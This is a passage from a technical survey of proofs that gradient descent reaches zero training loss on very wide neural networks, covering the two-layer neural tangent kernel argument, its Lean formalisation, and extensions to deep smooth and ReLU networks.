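# Global convergence of gradient descent for wide neural networks: from two layers to deep, residual and convolutional architectures

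## Two-layer networks in 2018: the convergence theorem and its proof

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, called neurons, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training a network means choosing the weights so that its outputs on a set of examples match given target values, the labels. The training loss measures the remaining mismatch. Most networks are trained by some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Global convergence means that this procedure brings the training loss down to its smallest possible value, which is zero for a network large enough to fit every example. It does not guarantee small errors on new data.

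Practitioners had seen networks reach zero training loss for years before anyone could prove that they would. In October 2018, Du, Poczós and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent achieves this for networks with a single hidden layer, provided the layer is extremely wide. Later theorems for deep, residual and convolutional networks follow the same plan and differ mainly in how they carry out each step.

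### Why reaching zero loss was a puzzle

Take n training examples, each an input vector xᵢ of d numbers with a label yᵢ that is a single number. A two-layer network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and m is its width:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The network is called two-layer because it has two layers of weights, the hidden weights wᵣ (one vector of d numbers per neuron) and the output weights aᵣ. For the activation σ, Du and colleagues use the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), so a neuron is active on an input x when wᵣ·x is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size however many neurons there are. This scaling is called the NTK parameterisation. The loss is the squared loss, Φ = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and gradient descent with step size η replaces the weights w by w − η∇Φ(w).

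Φ is not convex in the hidden weights, so a point with zero gradient need not be a global minimum. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Exchanging the weights of two hidden neurons that have the same output weight leaves the network's function unchanged. If Φ were convex, the midpoint between these two settings would be at least as good as either. But at the midpoint the two neurons have identical weights, so the network in effect has one neuron fewer, and its loss can be higher. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) showed that when the weights outnumber the examples, the loss is typically non-convex in every neighbourhood of a solution, however small. This is because the settings with zero loss typically form a curved surface, while the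 minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which cannot curve in this way.

In their main theorem, Du and colleagues froze the output weights and trained the hidden ones, which is the non-convex part of the problem. Training only the output weights would avoid this difficulty, since f is linear in them.

Helpful structure in the labels cannot be the explanation either. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on a dataset with random labels in place of the true ones. The networks still reached zero training error, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Convolutional networks still fit the data even when random pixels replaced the images. Philosophers and statisticians still discuss the experiment mostly for its bearing on generalisation, as *Benign interpolation and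 Occam's razor* (2026) does, but it also raises a question about optimisation. A network with far more weights than examples surely has some setting of the weights that fits any labels, but this does not explain why gradient descent, started at random, should find it.

Soudry and Carmon proved in 2016 that if md ≥ n, every differentiable local minimum has zero training error. But the ReLU loss has kinks, and Du and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that gradient descent ends at a differentiable minimum. Other earlier proofs required Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a hidden "planted" network. For general data, the known guarantee was convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may still be positive.

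### From weights to errors: the tangent kernel

The way out was to stop following the weights and to follow the n prediction errors instead. Write eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the error on example i, and e for the vector of all n errors. The gradient of the loss is −Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ), so one step of gradient descent moves the weights by η Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ). To first order, the prediction on xᵢ changes by the inner product of ∇f(xᵢ) with that movement, which is

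η Σⱼ Hᵢⱼeⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩.

The inner product of the two gradients, seen as a function of two inputs, is the tangent kernel, or neural tangent kernel (NTK). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced it earlier in 2018 in a study of infinitely wide networks. Its values on the training inputs form the n by n kernel matrix H, which Du and colleagues call the Gram matrix. Subtracting the change in the predictions from the old errors gives the error recursion:

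e(k+1) ≈ (I − ηH(k)) e(k).

The new error is approximately the old error multiplied by the identity minus the step size times the kernel matrix. This is approximate because a finite step also has higher-order effects. In gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights follow dw/dt = −∇Φ(w), and the errors satisfy de/dt = −H(t)e(t) exactly.

As a matrix of inner products, H has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose its smallest eigenvalue stays above some λ > 0 throughout training. With a small enough step size η, each step of the recursion then multiplies the length of the error vector by at most 1 − ηλ, so the loss falls exponentially in the number of steps, which optimisation theorists call a linear rate. The remaining difficulty is that H depends on the weights, which change at every step, and nothing in the argument so far prevents its smallest eigenvalue from falling to zero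 during training.

The same fact has a geometric form. The squared length of the gradient of Φ equals eᵀHe, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of H times the squared length of e, and that squared length is 2Φ. So

‖∇Φ‖² ≥ 2λ·Φ

wherever the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality: the squared gradient norm is at least a constant times the loss, so any point with zero gradient has zero loss. A function can satisfy it without being convex. Liu and colleagues build their account of wide networks on a version of this condition, and they prove a near-converse. If the kernel matrix has a zero eigenvalue at some weights, there are labels for which the gradient vanishes there although the loss does not. A network with fewer weights than examples always has such an eigenvalue, so it cannot satisfy the condition for every choice of labels. Nor does the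 inequality have to hold everywhere. Liu and colleagues show that it is enough for it to hold in a large enough ball around the starting point: the ball then contains a solution, and gradient descent from its centre converges to one exponentially fast.

### The theorem

For the ReLU network with output weights aᵣ of +1 or −1, the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m if neuron r is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. The kernel matrix entry Hᵢⱼ is therefore the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. As the width grows, that share approaches the probability that a random Gaussian neuron is active on both, and H approaches a fixed matrix H∞ that depends only on the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives H∞ in closed form. For unit-length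 inputs at an angle θ, the entry is cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π), so the diagonal entries are all ½.

Call the smallest eigenvalue of this limit matrix λ₀. Du and colleagues assume that λ₀ is positive, that every input has length one and that the labels are bounded. They draw each hidden weight vector from a standard Gaussian, choose each output weight as +1 or −1 by a fair coin, and train only the hidden layer on the squared loss. Let q be the acceptable probability of failure. If the width is at least of order

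m ≳ n⁶ / (λ₀⁴q³)

and the step size is at most of order λ₀/n², then with probability at least 1 − q over the random start, the errors after k steps satisfy

‖e(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖e(0)‖².

Under gradient flow, the same width gives the bound ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t)‖e(0)‖². A companion theorem covers gradient flow on both layers jointly, but requires one extra logarithmic factor in the width. The labels enter the theorem only through their size, so it covers random labels as well as true ones. The guaranteed rate does not depend on m, so increasing the width beyond the threshold does not improve it.

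The eigenvalue λ₀ measures how distinguishable the inputs are. It is at most ½, the average of the eigenvalues. It is zero if two inputs coincide, as it must be because no function can give one input two different labels. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, λ₀ is roughly θ/(2π). Any dataset containing two examples 0.1 radians apart therefore has λ₀ of at most about 0.018, which makes the factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the width at least about nine million.

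### The proof in four ingredients

Du and colleagues prove that the limit matrix H∞ is positive definite (ingredient 1), that is, λ₀ > 0, whenever no two inputs are parallel. They attach to each input x a function of a weight vector w, equal to x where w·x ≥ 0 and to zero elsewhere. The entries of H∞ are the inner products of these functions under the Gaussian distribution, so H∞ is positive definite exactly when the functions are linearly independent. The function for xᵢ jumps across the plane w·xᵢ = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these planes are all different, and some point on the i-th plane lies on none of the others. Near that point the i-th function jumps and all the others are continuous, so a weighted sum of the n functions can vanish only if the i-th coefficient is zero. This holds for every i, so the functions are linearly independent. The argument relies on the kink in the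 ReLU, so smooth activations need a different one.

At the random start, H(0) is close to H∞ (ingredient 2). Each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, with mean equal to the matching entry of H∞. By Hoeffding's inequality, each entry is within roughly 1/√m of its mean, up to logarithms. Over all n² entries, the two matrices differ by at most about n/√m. A width of order n²/λ₀², again up to logarithms, is therefore enough to make the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) larger than ¾λ₀.

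If the weights move little, H changes little (ingredient 3). H depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are active on which inputs. Suppose every weight vector stays within distance R of its starting point. A neuron can then switch on or off for the input xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero. The starting value of wᵣ·xᵢ is standard Gaussian, so the chance of this is at most about 0.8R, and the expected change in any entry of H is of order R. Du and colleagues add up all n² entries and conclude that, with probability 1 − q, H moves by at most a constant times n²R/q. Choosing R of order qλ₀/n² keeps the smallest eigenvalue above ½λ₀ at every point within that distance.

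Li and Liang (2018) had published the underlying observation two months earlier, in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. They showed that the wider the network, the less likely any given activation is to change within a fixed number of steps, and that the weights end training near their random initial values. They worked with the cross-entropy loss, used for classification, and with data drawn from well-separated clusters. Their proof compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" computed with the activation pattern frozen at its initial state. The two coincide for most neurons during the relevant stretch of training, and the pseudo gradient is large unless the error is already small. By treating every example as its own cluster, they also obtained a result for arbitrary labels, with a width polynomial in n and 1/δ, where δ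 is the smallest distance between two inputs. Their width grows as the target error shrinks, so their result does not guarantee convergence to zero loss at any finite width, whereas the width in Du and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the target error.

Small movement and fast decay support each other (ingredient 4). Ingredient 3 needs the weights to stay near their start, which they do because the error decays quickly, and that decay in turn needs ingredient 3. While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least ½λ₀, the squared error decays like exp(−λ₀t). Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the length of the error vector, so the total distance it travels is at most of order √n·‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m). If m is large enough, this distance is less than the allowance R. Suppose some neuron nevertheless reaches distance R from its start, and let T be the first time this happens. The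 eigenvalue bound held until T, so the neuron has travelled less than R, which is a contradiction. Therefore no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the bounds hold for all time.

The theorem requires the network to be wide enough that the distance travelled stays below R. Since the squared initial error is of order n/q, this condition becomes m ≳ n⁶/(λ₀⁴q³). Du and colleagues used only elementary probability bounds and expected the exponents to come down, and later work reduced them.

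Gradient descent takes finite steps, so some neurons may switch during a step, and the second-order change in the predictions no longer vanishes. Du and colleagues bound the switches with the counting argument of ingredient 3, and the second-order change by η²n² times the squared error. The gain of ηλ₀ per step exceeds η²n² only if η is smaller than about λ₀/n², which explains the condition on the step size. Induction over the steps then replaces the argument about a first moment in time.

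A wide network can learn even though its weights barely move. Each of the m neurons travels a distance of order 1/√m and contributes to the output with a factor 1/√m, but gradient descent moves the neurons in coordinated directions, so their combined effect on the output is of order one. Training is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point. Arora and colleagues prove that in this regime, for small initial weights and a large width, the loss after k steps is approximately ½‖(I − ηH∞)ᵏy‖², where y is the vector of labels. The loss therefore falls faster when the labels line up with the eigenvectors of H∞ that have large eigenvalues. On two-class subsets of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, the true labels line up with these eigenvectors much better than random labels do, which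 explains why random labels take longer to fit.

### A worked example

Take n = 100 and λ₀ = 0.1, and drop all constants, logarithms and the failure probability.

| Quantity | Order of magnitude | n = 100, λ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Width at which H(0) is close to H∞ (ingredient 2) | n²/λ₀² | 10⁶ |
| Movement allowed per neuron, R (ingredient 3) | λ₀/n² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Movement that occurs per neuron (ingredient 4) | n/(λ₀√m) | 1000/√m |
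| Width at which the movement fits the allowance | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Step size | λ₀/n² | 10⁻⁵ |

A million neurons would be enough for a well-behaved kernel matrix at the start. Keeping it well-behaved throughout training raises the requirement to 10¹⁶, so ingredients 3 and 4 account for ten of the sixteen orders of magnitude. The guaranteed progress is also slow, because each step is only guaranteed to multiply the squared error by at most 1 − 5·10⁻⁷. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1.4 million steps.

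Experiments suggest that the mechanism sets in at much smaller widths than the theorem requires. Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths for 100 passes over 1,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional sphere, with random Gaussian labels. As the width grew, the loss fell faster, fewer activations changed, and the maximum distance moved by any neuron shrank. The theorem would require more than 10¹⁸ neurons for 1,000 points, so the experiments support the qualitative picture but do not test the theorem at the widths it covers.

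Part of the gap comes from the ReLU. For an activation with a Lipschitz derivative, such as tanh, moving the weights by R changes every entry of H by at most a constant times R, with no need to count switches. The matrix then moves by about nR instead of n²R, and the same arithmetic gives n⁴ instead of n⁶. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) obtained this exponent as the one-hidden-layer case of its theorem for deep networks.

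### A machine-checked version

For eight years the argument was checked only by ordinary mathematical review. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) then gave a version for smooth activations that the proof assistant Lean has checked. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions, so no hypothesis can be lost between lemmas. The Lean code is about 76,600 lines long.

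Zhu's network has one hidden layer with tanh activation. Gradient flow trains both layers of weights, but each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, stays fixed. To initialise the network, Zhu draws m/2 neurons at random, duplicates each, and gives the two copies output weights +1 and −1. The copies cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero and the initial error is the label vector, which removes one random quantity from the proof. λ₀ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix for both layers. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − q, the flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖e(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2).

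Lean has checked ingredients 2, 3 and 4, but ingredient 1 remains an assumption. It can fail for a bad choice of random weights. For example, if every neuron started at zero, the tanh kernel matrix would reduce to the matrix of inner products of the inputs, which is singular whenever n exceeds d. Mathematicians have proved on paper that the assumption holds for Gaussian weights and non-parallel inputs, but nobody has yet formalised those proofs in Lean. The clearest benefit of formalisation was in ingredient 4, where an earlier version of the work assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves and the current version derives it by the argument about a first moment of escape.

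Zhu makes every constant explicit and so can give actual widths. I report them in the notation used above, though Zhu writes m for the number of inputs and p for the width. For 16 training points drawn at random from the sphere in 8 dimensions, with a failure probability of 0.01 and ‖y‖² = n, λ₀ is between 0.048 and 0.066. The condition on the initial matrix then requires about 2·10⁸ neurons, and the condition on its later movement requires 2.5·10¹⁵ to 5.4·10¹⁵. For 32 points in 16 dimensions, the movement condition requires between 1.0·10¹⁶ and 5.5·10¹⁶. These figures come from multiplying n⁴/λ₀⁴ by a constant of roughly 450,000. In the worked example above, with n = 100 and λ₀ = 0.1, this formula would give about 4.5·10¹⁷. That is more than the ReLU estimate, despite the better exponent, because the ReLU estimate left out its constants.

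Zhu also found that a sharper estimate of the variance in the matrix concentration bound reduces the width that ingredient 2 requires. At a fixed tolerance, the reduction is by a factor of 36 to 53 for 16 points and 94 to 121 for 32. These factors are numerical estimates, and Zhu has not yet built the sharper bound into the main theorem. Doing so would not reduce the overall width requirement, which the movement condition determines. Zhu says that the result certifies the classical theory and does not extend it to networks of practical size.

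### What breaks with a second hidden layer

Du and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a conjecture that the same argument would work at any depth. The kernel matrix of a deep network is a sum with one term per layer, and none of the terms has a negative eigenvalue. The error recursion does not change, so it would be enough for the sum to start near a fixed matrix with a positive smallest eigenvalue and to stay there. This is harder to prove than in a two-layer network, where the hidden neurons receive the fixed training inputs xᵢ. The second hidden layer of a deeper network receives the outputs of the first, which are random at the start and change during training.

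Liu and colleagues give a formula that isolates the effect. They split a network into a lower part and an upper part that takes the lower part's outputs as its inputs. The kernel matrix of the whole network is the upper part's kernel matrix, evaluated at those outputs, plus a term from the lower part's weights. This second term has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot reduce the smallest eigenvalue. But the upper part's matrix must now keep a positive smallest eigenvalue at every set of inputs the lower part produces during training, not just at one fixed set.

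Each ingredient becomes harder as a result. The limit matrix no longer has a one-line formula and has to be built layer by layer, each from the one below. At the start, the random deviation in the first layer's matrix passes into the second and grows on the way. In the analysis by Du, Lee and colleagues, this growth is exponential in the number of layers for plain fully connected networks. During training, the second layer's part of the kernel matrix changes even if that layer's own weights stay fixed. Some neurons may also move far from their initial weights, so Du, Lee and colleagues instead bound the average movement across a layer. Finally, the argument that small movement and fast decay imply each other has to hold for all layers at once, because bounding how far one layer's inputs drift requires bounding the movement of every layer beneath it.

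## Deep fully connected networks with smooth activations (November 2018)

In November 2018, a month after the two-layer theorem, Du, Lee and colleagues proved the conjecture for deep fully connected networks with smooth activations. Gradient descent brings the training loss to zero at a linear rate, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The same paper has theorems for residual and convolutional networks, which require a width polynomial in depth.

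### The network and the theorem

The network has L hidden layers of m neurons each. Layer h multiplies the output of the layer below by a weight matrix W⁽ʰ⁾, applies the activation σ to every coordinate and rescales:

x⁽ʰ⁾ = √(c/m) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾), with h running from 1 to L.

The recursion starts from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and the network's output is f(x) = a·x⁽ᴸ⁾. Every weight is initialized as an independent standard Gaussian. The constant is c = 1/E[σ(z)²], where z is a standard Gaussian, which keeps the output of every wide layer close to length one when the input has length one.

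Gradient descent trains all the weights, including the output weights a, on the squared loss. In the first version of the paper, Du, Lee and colleagues kept a fixed and assumed that the smallest eigenvalue was positive, and the base of the exponential depended on the data. In the version published in 2019, they train a as well, prove that the eigenvalue is positive, and obtain a base that does not depend on the data.

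The inputs must have length one, no two may be parallel, and the labels must be bounded. Opposite inputs x and −x count as parallel. If σ is odd, as tanh is, then f(−x) = −f(x) for any weights, so the network cannot fit the same non-zero label at both x and −x.

The activation must be Lipschitz, smooth, analytic and not a polynomial. Lipschitz means that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input, smooth means that its derivative is also Lipschitz, and analytic means that near every point it equals its Taylor series around that point. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), and tanh meet all four conditions. The ReLU is neither smooth nor analytic because of its kink.

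Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of a limiting kernel matrix H∞, defined below, and q the failure probability, as before. The theorem requires a width of at least order

m ≳ 2^O(L) · max{ n⁴/λ₀⁴, n/q, n² log(Ln/q)/λ₀² },

where O(L) stands for some constant times L, and a step size η of at most order λ₀/(n²·2^O(L)). With probability at least 1 − q, the loss after k steps is then at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its initial value. The theorem covers gradient descent on the full training set. Du, Lee and colleagues expected it to extend to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, but did not prove this.

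### The limiting kernel matrix

Of the L + 1 parts that make up the network's kernel matrix, one for each set of weights, Du, Lee and colleagues use only the part that comes from W⁽ᴸ⁾, the weights of the last hidden layer. A lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue also holds for the whole sum, since the other parts have no negative eigenvalues. Leaving them out weakens the guaranteed rate somewhat, but the remaining part has a short formula:

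H⁽ᴸ⁾ᵢⱼ = (xᵢ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾·xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾) · (c/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² σ′(zᵢᵣ)σ′(zⱼᵣ).

Here zᵢᵣ is the input to the activation of neuron r in the last hidden layer on example i. The parts from lower layers also contain products of all the weight matrices above them.

To find the limit of this matrix for large m, take two examples and hold the layers below layer h fixed. Each neuron in layer h has its own Gaussian weight vector w, so the two numbers it receives, w·xᵢ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ and w·xⱼ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾, are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is the inner product of the two outputs of the layer below. The inner product of the outputs of layer h is an average over its m neurons, so in a wide layer it is close to an expectation. Because all outputs have length one in the limit, a single number ρₕ per pair of examples describes each layer:

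ρ₀ = xᵢ·xⱼ and ρₕ = F(ρₕ₋₁), where F(ρ) = c·E[σ(u)σ(v)]

and u and v are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. The last hidden layer needs σ′ in place of σ, and c·E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] is the derivative F′(ρ). The limit matrix therefore has entries

H∞ᵢⱼ = ρ·F′(ρ), with ρ taken after L − 1 layers.

Its diagonal entries all equal F′(1). For L = 1 this is the limit matrix of the two-layer theorem, up to the factor c.

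The sine function meets all the conditions on σ and gives a closed form, F(ρ) = sinh(ρ)/sinh(1). Two inputs with inner product 0.9 then have ρ₁ = 0.87, ρ₂ = 0.84 and ρ₉ = 0.48, so the layers gradually make them less similar.

Du, Lee and colleagues prove λ₀ > 0 layer by layer, using the same recursion. Suppose some weighted sum Σᵢ bᵢσ(w·xᵢ) is zero for every w. Differentiating it n − 1 times in w gives a sum of the (n − 1)-fold tensor powers of the xᵢ, with coefficients bᵢσ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(w·xᵢ). These tensor powers are linearly independent when no two inputs are parallel, so every coefficient must be zero. If σ is analytic and not a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere, and the zeros of each derivative are isolated. Some w therefore makes σ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(w·xᵢ) non-zero for every i, which forces every bᵢ to be zero. Hence the matrix of the ρ₁ values is positive definite, and its entries are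 the inner products of n linearly independent vectors. No two of these vectors are parallel, so the argument applies again at the next layer, and a version with σ′ handles the last step.

Analyticity is convenient here but not essential. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had already proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the full limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere for any Lipschitz activation that is not a polynomial. The bias terms in their networks also let the result cover opposite inputs. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) uses the same method, expanding σ in Hermite polynomials, to show that the kernel formed by the layer outputs is positive definite at any finite depth.

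### How errors grow from layer to layer

At a finite width, the inner products at the random start differ from their limits. Drawing m random neurons causes an error ε of order √(log(Ln/q)/m) in each entry of the first layer's matrix. The next layer adds an error of the same size and also passes on the one it receives, multiplied by at most a constant C that depends on σ. So

errorₕ ≤ C·errorₕ₋₁ + ε,

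and after L layers the bound is 2^O(L)·ε. With C = 2, ten layers turn ε into 1,023ε. Since the error falls only as 1/√m, undoing this takes about a million times the width.

As in the two-layer proof, keeping the smallest eigenvalue near λ₀ at the start requires entry errors of order λ₀/n, which gives the term n² log(Ln/q)/λ₀² in the width condition. The term n/q ensures that every layer's output has length between ½ and 2 on all n examples. Du, Lee and colleagues derive it from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, so the failure probability enters as 1/q rather than in a logarithm.

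The term n⁴/λ₀⁴ comes from the training phase, where the proof has to measure movement differently from the two-layer proof, which showed that no single neuron could move far. In a deep network, a neuron's gradient also depends on how strongly the final output responds to that neuron, and this response depends on all the weight matrices above it. The norms of those matrices bound the length of the vector of all m responses, but a few neurons could account for most of that length.

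Du, Lee and colleagues therefore bound the scaled Frobenius norm ‖W⁽ʰ⁾(k) − W⁽ʰ⁾(0)‖_F/√m. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so this quantity is the root-mean-square distance that the layer's neurons have moved. The unscaled norm stays below a bound that does not depend on m, so the typical neuron moves by about 1/√m.

A bound on the average movement of the neurons is enough because the activation is smooth. The value of σ′ at a neuron changes by at most a constant times the change in that neuron's input, so a few neurons that move far have a limited effect on a sum over all m. If the scaled norm is at most R in every layer, the matrix H⁽ᴸ⁾ moves by at most 2^O(L)·nR, and its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero when R is below λ₀/(n·2^O(L)). The fast decay of the errors limits the actual movement to about 2^O(L)·n/(λ₀√m). Comparing these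 two bounds gives m ≳ 2^O(L)·n⁴/λ₀⁴, and induction over the steps completes the proof as before.

The step size shrinks with depth for a similar reason. The bound on the second-order change in the predictions over one step grows exponentially with L because it contains products of the norms of the weight matrices. Since each step is guaranteed to reduce the loss by a fraction ηλ₀/2, the number of steps in the guarantee also grows exponentially, even if the network is wide enough.

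### How small the smallest eigenvalue can be

Du, Lee and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive but do not bound it from below in terms of n and L. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) describe this as a general gap in work on multi-layer networks, which either assumed eigenvalues bounded away from zero or covered only two-layer networks. Their bounds are for ReLU networks. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) gives a lower bound for a class of deep networks when the inputs are drawn independently from a suitable distribution.

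The gap matters because the required width depends on the fourth power of λ₀, and because λ₀ falls exponentially with depth for some activations. Whether it does depends on the slope F′(1). If the slope is below one, F brings every pair of inputs closer together at each layer. For softplus the slope is about 0.32, so each layer reduces 1 − ρ to less than a third of its previous value. The table gives λ₀ for two inputs with inner product 0.9, calculated from the recursion.

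| Hidden layers | λ₀ with sine | λ₀ with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.00037 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0000012 |

Adding more training examples can only lower these values. Going from one softplus layer to ten multiplies n⁴/λ₀⁴ by almost 10¹⁸, in addition to the factor 2^O(L). Du, Lee and colleagues give softplus as their example of a suitable activation.

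Including the other parts of the kernel matrix would not help. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) analyses the full limiting kernel and calls the regime with slope below one the ordered phase. In this phase, all entries of the matrix converge to a single value as depth grows, so the limit has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, grows exponentially with depth.

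Sine and tanh behave in the opposite way because they have mean zero under a Gaussian input. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, proved that for every non-linear activation with mean zero and variance one, the condition number of the limiting kernel matrix approaches its best value, 1, exponentially fast with depth. The theorem applies once the depth exceeds a threshold that grows with log n and log(1/δ), where δ is the data separation. Any activation can be centred by subtracting a constant. Without centring, Agarwal and colleagues show only that the inner products converge to some common value between 0 and 1, and for softplus that value is 1.

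In the experiments of *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020), networks with slope above one, the chaotic phase, had well-conditioned kernel matrices at every depth, but they trained as kernel theory predicts only when the depth was tiny compared with the width. In the ordered phase, the kernel hardly changes during training, but it is nearly singular. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) bounds its change by a quantity that tends to zero with depth. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) found that the kernel becomes trivial in both phases as the number of layers grows. In the chaotic phase, this doesn't prevent the network from fitting the training data, but it harms predictions on new inputs.

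*Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) showed that λ₀ can be tiny even with one hidden layer if the activation is smooth and the inputs span few dimensions. For 20 inputs spread evenly over half a circle and one layer of sine neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is about 5·10⁻²¹, so n⁴/λ₀⁴ is above 10⁸⁶. The theorem applies because the inputs are far from parallel, but the network it requires is too large to build. The paper also found that the ReLU avoids this problem, since its kink keeps all the eigenvalues large under mild assumptions on the data, and that enough depth removes it for smooth activations.

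### Whether the exponential factor is real

In a footnote, Du, Lee and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that fully connected networks necessarily need exponential width. The formula for error growth shows how the exponential factor arises in their analysis, and they expect it may be avoidable with specific activations and careful initialisation.

The proof's constants support this suspicion. To bound how far a change in one layer spreads, the proof multiplies the largest factors by which the weight matrices can stretch any vector. This factor is about 2√m for an m by m Gaussian matrix, although a typical vector stretches only by √m. The proof allows for another doubling during training. For softplus, the result is a factor of just over 4 per layer, which enters the width condition about four times for each layer. The 2^O(L) in front of n⁴/λ₀⁴ is therefore at least 6·10²³ for ten layers.

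The condition on the step size looks even more pessimistic. For ten softplus layers, the same constants require a step size nearly 10²⁹ times smaller than λ₀/n². But in the wide limit, the error recursion is stable whenever η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the full kernel matrix. For softplus, that eigenvalue is at most about 1.5n at any depth, so a step size of order 1/n would work, although the small λ₀ would still make training slow.

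Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, addressed the exponential dependence on depth. They bounded the second derivatives of f, which control how fast its gradient can change, by a constant times 1/√m. The constant grows polynomially with L, apart from a factor 1 + γ²ᴸ, where γ is roughly twice the standard deviation of the initial weights plus a small allowance for training. If the initial weights are small enough that γ is at most 1, the bound grows only polynomially with L. In the scaling that Du, Lee and colleagues use, γ is about 2.1 for softplus and 3.2 for tanh, so the bound still grows exponentially.

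However, small initial weights also reduce λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. With γ at most 1, an initial weight matrix shrinks a typical vector to half its length or less. If the slope of the activation never exceeds one, as Banerjee and colleagues assume, the difference between the outputs for two inputs also halves at every layer. This eigenvalue then falls by a factor of about four per layer, so the exponential dependence on depth moves from the curvature bound to λ₀. A proof based on the kernel matrix would still need width exponential in depth. Banerjee and colleagues instead prove convergence using a condition on the average gradient of the predictions.

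In a footnote, Du, Lee and colleagues name the ReLU as an activation for which the exponential dependence on depth may be avoidable. Theorems for deep ReLU networks with polynomial dependence on depth appeared the same month.

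## Deep fully connected networks with ReLU activations (November 2018)

The proof for smooth activations uses smoothness to bound the change in the kernel matrix and to keep the second-order change in each step of gradient descent small. Both arguments fail for the ReLU, because an arbitrarily small change in a neuron's input can move σ′ from 0 to 1, and the loss has kinks where it has no second derivative.

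The two-layer proof handled the kinks by counting the neurons that switch on or off, but it relied on fixed inputs and a bound on the movement of every neuron, neither of which is available in a deep network. In November 2018, two groups found ways to count the switches under weaker conditions, and both obtained a required width that is polynomial in depth. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, worked mainly on regression. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, worked on binary classification.

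### The theorem for regression

Allen-Zhu and colleagues simplified an argument they had developed for recurrent networks. Their network has a first layer A, then L hidden layers of m ReLU neurons, then an output layer B that produces k numbers:

x⁽⁰⁾ = σ(Ax), x⁽ʰ⁾ = σ(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) for h from 1 to L, f(x) = Bx⁽ᴸ⁾.

Gradient descent trains the matrices W⁽ʰ⁾ on the squared loss Φ, while A and B keep their random initial values. The entries of A and W⁽ʰ⁾ start as independent Gaussians with variance 2/m (He initialisation), and those of B with variance 1/k. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which sets about half of the coordinates to zero. This is the standard parameterisation, because the factor 1/m is in the variance. Its gradients are larger than in the NTK parameterisation, so its step sizes are smaller by a factor of m, and the resulting training is the same.

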